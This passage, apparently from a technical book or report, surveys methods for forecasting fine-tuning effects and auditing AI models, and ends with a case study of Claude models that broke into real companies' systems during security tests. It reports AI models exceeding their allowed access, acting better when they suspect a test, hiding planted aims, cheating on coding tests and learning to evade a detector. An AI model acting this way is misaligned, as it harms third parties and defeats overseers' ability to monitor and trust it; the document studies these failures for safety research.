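Suppose the bank plans to fine-tune its model on 20,000 decisions by its own loan officers. A persona vector gives a quick estimate of whether this data will strengthen an unwanted trait. The developer takes the difference between average activations for answers with and without the trait, v, and scores each training example:

score = v · (a_training − a_own)

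Here a_training is the average activation for the answer in the dataset, and a_own is the average activation for the answer the model would have written itself. If v = (0.6, 0.8), a_training = (3, 2) and a_own = (1, 1), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. An answer that shows the trait only as strongly as the model's own would score 0, because the model would learn little more of the trait from it.

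In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) show that this score roughly approximates an influence estimate. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. They tested such rankings by retraining Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B without the highest-scoring examples, which substantially reduced the trait in every case. A test on a real dataset, also described on the website of the research group FAR.AI, used a simpler score without a_own. A model trained on only the 5% of examples with the safest scores was as capable as one trained on the full dataset and gave fewer harmful answers.

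Predicting the effect of a whole dataset is harder than ranking its examples. *Where do LLM values come from* averaged activation differences over datasets to forecast how the priority of 265 values would change in several open models. The forecasts mostly correlated positively with the actual changes, but the researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive". Many values rise or fall with a model's general tendency to refuse, so a method can score well by predicting that tendency alone.

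The best published correlation between forecast and measured changes comes from preference data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) based their forecast on how much more often groups of SAE features were active in chosen answers than in rejected ones. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data and measured how the same features had changed in its answers. The forecast accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (a correlation of about 0.95). For changes tied to one kind of prompt, it accounted for 58% (a correlation of about 0.76). Some of these kinds of prompt made up only 0.1% of the data.

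These figures probably overstate how well the method predicts behaviour in use, because the prompts came from the same dataset and the same SAE measured both the forecast and the result. The qualitative findings are more persuasive. The forecast pointed to preference pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and after training the model refused fewer unsafe requests. Ai2, the institute that published the data, notes that researchers knew to test for this. The method also found a greater willingness to write stories about characters whose gas kills fish in a pond, which nobody had thought to test for.

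Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports case studies on models of up to 70 billion parameters. Knowing about a problem was not always enough to fix it. For example, the trained model invented many more web links on sensitive topics, and the available remedies only partly reduced the number.

A riskier shortcut imitates training by steering. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged a dataset's activations, added the result to the untrained model's activations and asked it about its preferences. The datasets looked harmless but contained hidden biases. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

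| Share of answers naming | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda as favourite animal | 13% | 26% | 30% |
| The UK as favourite place | 5% | 13% | 11% |
| Ronald Reagan as favourite leader | 9% | 22% | 98% |
| New York City as favourite place | 76% | 83% | 3% |

Two forecasts were close, one was far too low and one went in the wrong direction. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the forecast for pandas was 23% and the actual rate was 63%. The researchers also tried several steering strengths and reported the best result for each dataset, which a team making a real forecast couldn't do. A rise in the forecast may justify a closer look at the data, but the size of the rise means little.

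### Small trial runs

A team can also train briefly and extrapolate from the results. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predicted a model's final score from statistics about the dataset and measurements from a short standard trial run. They fitted their predictor on more than 900 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 370 others, and 95.1% of its forecasts were within 3 percentage points of the actual score. The forecasts were for performance on the intended task, and a model can do well on that task while also learning unwanted behaviour.

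Paulo and colleagues' experiments suggest that trial runs can reveal side effects too. Training on about 5% of their bad-advice dataset, roughly 300 examples, gave about the same misalignment rate as training on all of it, while 1% had little effect. But every example in that dataset was bad. If 20 of the bank's 20,000 decisions contained a harmful pattern, a random 5% would include about one of them, and the trial run would probably show no problem. The bank could score all the decisions first and include the highest-scoring ones in the trial. This would exaggerate any effect but make it easier to notice.

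### Why reinforcement learning is harder to forecast

In SFT and DPO, the developer can read every answer before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers during training, and they change as it learns, so the developer can tell little about the outcome from the prompts alone. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with two graders, one that rewarded accurate answers and one that rewarded inaccurate ones. Only the second caused widespread misbehaviour, although both gave the model only a score.

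The model's existing abilities are a better guide to how much it will improve. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that models with a higher pass@k before training generally had a higher one afterwards. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts at a problem has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, so reinforcement learning will probably have a success to reinforce.

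Predicting which problems a model will get better at is harder. According to *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), independent runs from the same starting model tended to fix the same problems, but measures of how close that model already was to solving them explained only a minority of this pattern. Checkpoints from earlier runs predicted it better, so keeping them can help a team make forecasts.

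*PoEM* (2026) combines existing models to preview the effects of a new reward without any training. It doesn't test whether the preview predicts unintended effects, such as rare failures. For now, the practical way to catch changes like GPT-6 Astra's growing control over its chain of thought is to save checkpoints often during training and compare them.

### When a detector becomes a training target

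A score that identifies bad examples can also become part of the training itself. Bhalla and colleagues subtract it from the reward:

new reward = reward − λ × detector score

The constant λ sets how strongly training penalises the trait. The method substantially reduced several traits the researchers had planted in the data, such as a habit of bringing up goblins. A separate model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers, which matters because the detector's own score would have been poor evidence of success.

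A model can lower a detector's score for a habit by dropping the habit or by keeping it in a form the detector doesn't detect. Suppose the detector reads the first number of a two-number activation, and the habit appears as (3, 0). If training moves it to (0, 3), the score falls from 3 to 0 but the habit is as strong as before. Reading the answers with a frozen copy of an earlier checkpoint prevents this shift, but the model can still learn wording that goes undetected. OpenAI chose not to train the raw chain of thought to look presentable because of a similar concern.

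Filtering the data before training is safer, because the model gets no reward for a low score. But a team that repeatedly filters with the same detector will keep whatever that detector misses. The team should therefore have at least one detector that it never uses to choose data or set rewards. If the bank uses its parental-leave probe to clean the 20,000 decisions, it should check the new version with the original test of removing the line about leave.

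## Testing whether inspection tools give true answers

The bank can check its parental-leave probe by deleting the line about leave and counting the refusals. Many other readings can't be checked this way. If an NLA describes the model as suspicious of an applicant, nobody can look up whether that is true. Before a team relies on such a reading, it should test the tool on cases where someone has planted the answer or an experiment can determine it.

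### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden flaw into a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known example in 2025. Their model, the variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that favors chocolate in recipes, had a hidden aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model acquired this aim. The first stage of training included made-up documents about a fictional research paper attributed to a group at the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as the preference for chocolate, but one was an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. In the second stage, SFT and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.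 An auditor who notices the preference for chocolate still has to find out what connects it to the model's other habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden aim. People can attempt the exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore describes AI agents that can attempt it repeatedly. Those agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism, but not with one whose training data left out the documents about the invented paper. The first SAE may have helped mainly by giving the agents an indirect way to search those documents.

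For the 2026 version, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text only. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents different sets of tools and asked them for the root cause. A report succeeded if it established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, and agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The SAE found features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them, and it didn't reliably help in any set-up.

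A 12% win rate is more useful than it looks if a team can make several attempts. Ten independent runs would have a 72% chance of including at least one win (1 − 0.88¹⁰). But about nine of the ten reports would miss the answer, and a team that didn't already know it would have to work out which report was right.

Agents using plain text search did very well when they could search only the pretraining data. They often typed "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. When they could search data from all the training stages, they did worse because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and looked mainly there. The NLA helped in that case.

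Several choices probably favoured the NLA. It started as a copy of the model organism, so its weights already contained information from the invented paper. A team would do the same in a real audit, but the SAE had no such advantage. The researchers also read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but never reward models. A team with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Finally, the researchers found that the earlier grading rules undervalued evidence from model internals, so they revised the rules to give such evidence more credit. They froze the new rules before grading all the runs, but the change mostly benefits tools that read internals.

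### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A test that uses only one planted aim is narrow. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

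Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| Added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the model's answer must start with | 51.6% |
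| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. In each, a second model writes a varied set of inputs for the investigator. Without these inputs, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. Some individual gains were much larger. For example, one model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, and chat alone exposed this in 1 of 16 runs. An SAE raised that to 8 and an activation oracle to 14, but two of the tools without internal access reached 15.

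Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's own audit on five models. The researchers had trained three of them to sabotage the company, and the other two were harmless. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves.

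### When asking the model would have been enough

An investigator with an inspection tool usually also talks to the model, so the tool may get credit for something the model would have revealed anyway. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and they designed a benchmark to remove it. They trained 720 small Gemma models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule based on some of ten fields. Under one such rule, the model answers yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to cite unrelated fields, such as the user's trust score.

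In one test, an agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they didn't, gradient attribution improved the agent's accuracy by 3–5 percentage points, while the logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing did not reliably improve it. Gradients tended to reflect which fields decided the answer, whereas the other tools' outputs mostly reflected which field the model was processing and the value of that field. The word "logging" in a tool's word list was therefore not evidence that logging affected the decision.

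Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), that the tool's output adds about the model's decision beyond the examples, the explanation and the new case. If a truthful explanation fully determines the decision, I is 0 and even a perfect tool can't help. If I is 0.005, the gain can't exceed 5 percentage points.

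### Model organisms can mislead in both directions

Narrow training can leave such clear traces that almost any tool finds them, but it can also damage a model in ways that hide the planted flaw. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares model organisms with the models they were trained from. It scores their general knowledge, their chat quality, and the naturalness of their written reasoning and activations, with 100% meaning no difference from the original. The *Pando* models scored 86% for chat quality and only 47% for natural reasoning.

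They then retrained 80 of these models on the same rules with DPO instead of SFT, which restored much of the lost general ability. The logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. Its poor result in *Pando* may therefore come partly from damage to the models, although the evidence is only a correlation.

Szablewski and colleagues found a similar problem across 61 small models. How easily a tool could read a planted habit depended on the training method, the habit and the base model. It varied widely even among models that showed the habit equally strongly. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models, the logit lens did better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76).

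A simple way to repair a damaged model organism is to mix its weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

The planted behaviour is at full strength when q = 1. Lowering q restores ordinary abilities but weakens the behaviour, so a team should look for a value that keeps enough of both.

Wang and colleagues also made model organisms with medical biases, including a tendency to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis. They tested these on pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's sex or another trigger. A bank that trains a model organism to be biased against parental leave needs the same check, using pairs of loan applications that differ only in whether the applicant took leave. If the model organism refuses both applicants, it has learned to refuse loans regardless of leave, and a tool that finds no sign of a bias against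 leave may be right.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Even a well-made model organism makes inspection tools look better than they would on an ordinary model. A planted aim often appears in the activations as a topic unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models when the user has asked for an omelette recipe. When ordinary training produces odd behaviour, the trigger is often a detail of the prompt, which any reading of the activations would include anyway.

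*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviour of this kind. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program that picks a random number. The program's parameters were named "max" and "min", but it added "min" to "max", so its results could go above "max". Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", it gave the wrong range in 1 of 30. An automated system found thousands of such behaviours, mostly in real conversations, and tested possible causes by editing the prompt, for about $1–2 per investigation.

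The researchers then showed another agent, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit. It had to estimate the chance that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs didn't improve its predictions. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, they changed its score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool and couldn't get a better result. The readings usually mentioned both the detail and the behaviour but hardly ever connected the two. When an edit did change the behaviour, NLA explanations stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

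Karvonen and colleagues also tested the defence that NLAs are for suggesting causes, not confirming them. They used four published case studies, including the answers in Russian and the 491 that, according to the tool, should have been 492. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, both trained before the NLA paper came out, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three in at least 60% of attempts. For the Russian answers, Opus 4.1 included it in the first three in all ten attempts and Opus 4.5 in six.

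This weakens the claim that Anthropic needed the NLA to think of badly translated training data. But the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so the descriptions may have been more helpful than a fresh bug report. A developer also has to choose between the guesses, and the early, persistent mentions of Russian were a reason to check the translations first.

However, the prediction test covered only behaviour that a clean prompt edit can change, and developers most want inspection tools for questions where no such edit exists.

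### Checking a reading when nobody can observe the truth

One such question is whether a model believes it is being tested, a belief that can make it behave better than it would with real users. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also suspect one without writing it, and then developers have nothing to compare a tool's reading with.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem by varying factors that should make Claude Opus 4.6 more or less likely to suspect a test, then checking whether the NLA readings changed accordingly. They took explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 referred to a test. A language model graded the explanations, and its grades matched the researchers' on 97% of the 186 they had graded by hand.

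Researchers first compared readings from tests with readings from real use. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the readings showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test in writing. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding. The readings showed such awareness in 2 of 50 real coding sessions from inside Anthropic, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations, and in less than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai use.

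The 5% threshold is rather low. The Wilson interval for 2 in 50 runs from about 1% to 13%, so an evaluation at 6% may not differ from ordinary coding work. Flagging a transcript if the explanation for any of its 50 tokens is flagged also magnifies small errors. A grader that wrongly flags 1 explanation in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. These problems cast much less doubt on the results for SWE-bench and destructive coding.

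The researchers then made a steering vector by subtracting the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt saying that the model was being tested. Adding this vector raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. This shows that the NLA responds to the concept of a test, but it would probably do so even if the concept never influenced Claude's view of its situation.

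For the third check, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. For example, a chemistry question with four options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which one it was. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Together, these checks make it fairly likely that the readings track something like suspicion, but a reading of 20% doesn't mean there is a 20% chance that the model suspects a test. On the blackmail test, Claude wrote about its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a very long answer. Even explanations for tokens right next to a written suspicion didn't mention it. The measure is useful for comparing two versions of a test, but a low score doesn't prove that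 the model suspected nothing.

### What happens when researchers suppress the suspicion

Measuring whether a model suspects it is being tested matters most if that suspicion changes what the model does. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an experiment on 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, and in over 80% it wrote that it suspected a test.

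The researchers then steered against 14 directions that seemed related to this suspicion. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. Steering against each of the 14 reduced the written suspicions. In some cases it also caused misbehaviour, mostly in 1–5% of scenarios and at most in 8–9%. Steering against ten random SAE features at the same strength caused none, so the misbehaviour was probably not due to the damage that any strong steering does.

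In one scenario, company emails revealed that a compliance scan was coming and that a maintenance window would let the model delete incriminating files without a trace. The unsteered model refused and didn't mention a test. When one of the directions was suppressed, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Suspicion of a test may therefore have contributed to the original refusal without appearing in the text. But the steered model didn't discuss whether it should delete the files, so the steering may have just made it reason less carefully.

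The effect depended heavily on the scenario. In 50 tests of research sabotage, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, while in tests about financial crime misbehaviour stayed at zero. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the tempting scenarios with no steering, so awareness of being tested doesn't explain all of the newer model's better behaviour. The 8–9% is also the highest of many results, so quoting it alone overstates the effect.

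Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 writes about being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations of tests seem largely distinguishable from those of real use. So far, the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

### Whether SAEs beat simpler methods

An accurate inspection tool adds little if a method that needs less compute gives the same answers. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. Linear probes did better and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research lower priority in 2025 and turned to problems where it could measure a practical benefit.

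In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion. SAEs seemed promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, yet adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

Reconstruction accuracy, the usual measure of SAE quality, would not have revealed these weaknesses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that the features mean anything, just as an NLA can score well when its explanations contain invented details.

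Supporters of SAEs can reply that these comparisons favor probes, because the researchers already knew what to look for. OpenAI's researchers, for example, had no label for the "toxic persona" when an SAE led them to it. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the probing results, accepts that a future form of SAE may be useful, but distinguishes this hope from the belief that current SAEs are great.

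The reply is fair, but if SAEs' strength is discovery, they should beat other discovery methods. In each of the two auditing benchmarks, another method did better on average.

### How investigators misuse good tools

A tool can give correct readings and still lead its user to a wrong conclusion. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists over-trusted and misused interpretability tools, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Those tools explained much simpler models than today's. Readings now come in fluent sentences, which are easier to understand than charts but probably also make over-trust more likely.

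Newer evidence comes mostly from studies in which AI agents use the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced good evidence when tested on their own often failed to help an AI agent conducting an investigation.

The agent often left the tool unused. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The tool's output also shaped what the agent investigated. After reading transcripts from Petri, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of those runs it pursued ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised on its own. Steering models towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

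At other times, the agent had the right clue but couldn't use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE results included features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a stronger investigator would probably avoid some of these errors. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8 also got no benefit from its tools when it predicted the effects of prompt edits.

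For human users, a team can run a placebo test. Half of the developers see the real readings for a refused loan application, and the other half see readings from a different application. If both groups are equally sure of their diagnosis, the display is convincing them whether or not it shows the right readings. The test should also record whether each diagnosis was right, because users can be less frustrated with a tool without understanding a run noticeably better, as the small AgentStepper study showed.

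### An acceptance test for a new tool

Suppose the bank is thinking of adopting an NLA to find out what its loan model holds against applicants. It could test the tool like this:

1. **Name the rival.** The team writes down the question the tool should answer and the cheapest other way to answer it. Here that is an investigator who edits applications and counts refusals.
2. **Plant faults and keep some models clean.** Someone outside the team trains 40 copies of the model with different hidden faults, using several training methods, and 20 copies on harmless data. This person checks that the copies still handle ordinary applications normally, and keeps the answers secret.
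3. **Compare blind.** Investigators examine 20 of the faulty copies with the NLA and 20 with only the rival method, in the same amount of time. They also examine the clean copies with the NLA. The team fixes the layer and the settings beforehand.
4. **Swap the readings.** In some cases, the investigators unknowingly get the NLA's output for another application.
5. **Use real decisions.** The team picks refusals from the bank's records, and investigators predict which edits would reverse them before anyone runs the edits.
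6. **Push the unobservable.** If the NLA reports suspicion of fraud, the reports should become more frequent when the team puts a mismatched total on a payslip, and rarer when it corrects the total.

Small tests can mislead. If investigators find 14 of 20 faults with the NLA and 8 of 20 without it, the difference is 30 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −1 to 54. With the same rates and 40 faulty copies in each group, the interval would run from 8 to 48. Even if the investigators flag none of the 20 clean copies, the true false-accusation rate could be as high as 14%.

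The bank should use the result to decide what to use the tool for. If the NLA beats the rival on planted faults but not on real decisions, investigators can use it to look for unexpected themes, but they shouldn't cite it as the reason for a refusal. If it does no better than the swapped readings, the bank should leave it out of the display. The bank should also repeat the test when it replaces the loan model, because a tool that found a fault at one layer of the old model may miss the same fault in the new one.

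## Investigating a real failure from first report to cause

When a model does damage in real use, investigators start with a complaint or a suspicious log entry. Unlike in an acceptance test, where somebody has planted the faults, nobody can tell them whether they have found the cause. Anthropic was in this position in the summer of 2026, after several Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. It published an explanation within a week of finding the first cases and withdrew the central part of it six weeks later.

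The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and the prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits. The models ran without the safeguards of released products, as is usual in tests of what a model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three incidents. A much longer Anthropic assessment, published in September, added a fourth.

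| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its practice target, went looking for it and broke into an unrelated system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | The company's system stopped responding |
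| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable, couldn't abort the task because the command didn't work, and entered a third party's machine | It used up its tokens |

### Searching the transcripts

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. An AI agent searched 141,006 runs, and Anthropic had identified the three incidents by the next day. But the search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

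The next search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for traces of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding known cases again is a sensible check on a search, but four is a small sample. By the Wilson interval, finding four out of four is compatible with a search that catches only half of such cases. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so an incident elsewhere might have left different traces. The choice of traces was still good, because a search for admissions in the chain of thought would have done badly on a model that kept describing the internet as a simulation.

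### What Mythos 5 could have known

Anthropic's investigators started with the chain of thought. At action 81 of 1,881, Mythos 5 wrote that a sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that if the network was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and not okay, but it concluded that it was probably in a simulation. From then on, it explained away nearly all evidence of a real network.

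To test whether the evidence was hard to read, the investigators showed each tool output on its own to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies took 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. In its chain of thought, the original had treated 1% that way, called 72% part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the investigators asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original. That may explain the 27% the original ignored, but not the 72% it called simulated. The gap was narrower for the internal research model while it was debating whether its surroundings were real, with copies taking 66% of the outputs as signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original run.

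The investigators also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers soon after it committed to publishing the package, but in only about 15% by action 250. Describing the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read raised the rate from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some risk and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its plans in 7%.

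Such answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had authorisation to access the real company's system. When the investigators then asked who had granted it, and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. That follow-up strongly suggested its own answer. The concessions show that Opus 4.7 could work out that it lacked permission when prompted, but they don't show that it had this in mind during the attack.

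### Testing rival explanations

In the more informative experiments, researchers edited the transcript just before a decisive moment, let the model continue from there repeatedly, and used an AI grader to count the harmful actions. The effect of each edit is evidence for or against a different explanation.

| Model | Possible explanation | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It would have stopped if the evidence had been clearer | Add signs of a real system | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but acted about as often, roughly 45% |
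| Mythos 5 | It went on because it was already under way | Add a reminder of which systems it may touch | 90% of replays stopped when the reminder came last, 40% when three turns of work followed it |
| Opus 4.7 | It mistook the company for a fictional one | Add a record of a long-established business | It engaged the company's system in 67% of replays instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | It thought it had permission | Add a notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% instead of 69% |
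| Internal research model | It stopped because it had recognised a real company | Replace the name with an invented one | None of the replays stopped, compared with 5.5% without the edit |

Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 therefore had different faults, although both attacked real systems in the same kind of test. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but treated the attack as permitted. Mythos 5 could be led to doubt that it was in a simulation, but it went ahead anyway. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route in every replay, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

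The result for the internal research model fits the July account least well, because that account had praised the model for stopping. When the investigators replayed up to ten actions from the moment the model recognised the company, it backed off in only 5.5% of rollouts. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If instead its behaviour in one stretch tends to repeat in the next, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. When told it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

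The replays have their own weaknesses. They start from transcripts full of the model's earlier conduct, which may lead it to keep behaving the same way. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the tool outputs. Anthropic trusts differences between edits more than any single rate, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison.

### What the activations added

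Two tools gave some sign that Mythos 5 had more doubt that the environment was simulated than it expressed in writing. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the template lens found words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly raised at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The chain of thought referred to a simulation at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%), NLA explanations described something as real although the nearby text had no such wording.

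The 19% also needs a control, because an NLA might describe a payment page as real by default, since most payment pages in its training text are. Readings from a run in an actual simulation would show how often that happens.

Investigators also looked for signs that the model was rationalising, meaning that it was constructing reasons for something it was going to do anyway. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4%) had NLA explanations that repeatedly contained phrases like "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these phrases may merely describe the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing. For the internal research model, the signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers where it said it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on, and it didn't appear reliably in answers where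 it stopped. But on that question, only 15 answers were left in which it didn't carry on, and a signal this rare would be missing from all 15 about half the time by chance.

Anthropic calls the internal evidence for Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own and weakly suggestive, which seems right. Most of the useful evidence in this investigation came from fresh copies, follow-up questions and edited replays, which require the ability to run the model but not access to its activations.

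### Looking for a cause in training

Finding out why Mythos 5 reasons like this was harder. Anthropic calls the fault biased reasoning, a tendency to read evidence in whatever way justifies the next step. One hypothesis was that reinforcement learning had rewarded it. A classifier flagged mild forms in 3.4% of Mythos 5's early training episodes and 2.0% of its late ones, so training doesn't seem to have encouraged them.

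Alternatively, the model may have learned to assume it was in a simulation because it usually was during training. In about 0.025% of episodes, it excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was fake. Most of these came from tasks on mock websites, some of which had no working solution. The model was right about the websites, and an assumption that is nearly always right in training could well persist in a test where it is wrong. But this behaviour also became rarer as training went on.

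The best lead was Anthropic's decision to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without exercises in which a task is impossible and the only rewarded outcome is to accept failure. Anthropic had also trained a version with a few of these exercises, but employees found the version without them much more usable, and the alignment tests of the time showed only a small difference. Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake. In a later experiment, it went back to a checkpoint from the middle of training and continued with a broader set of such exercises. The resulting model's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the checkpoint.

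Anthropic has a mitigation that works in its tests, but it has not identified a definite root cause. Newer models still fail, though less often. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so these results don't show how often they would do it on a real network.

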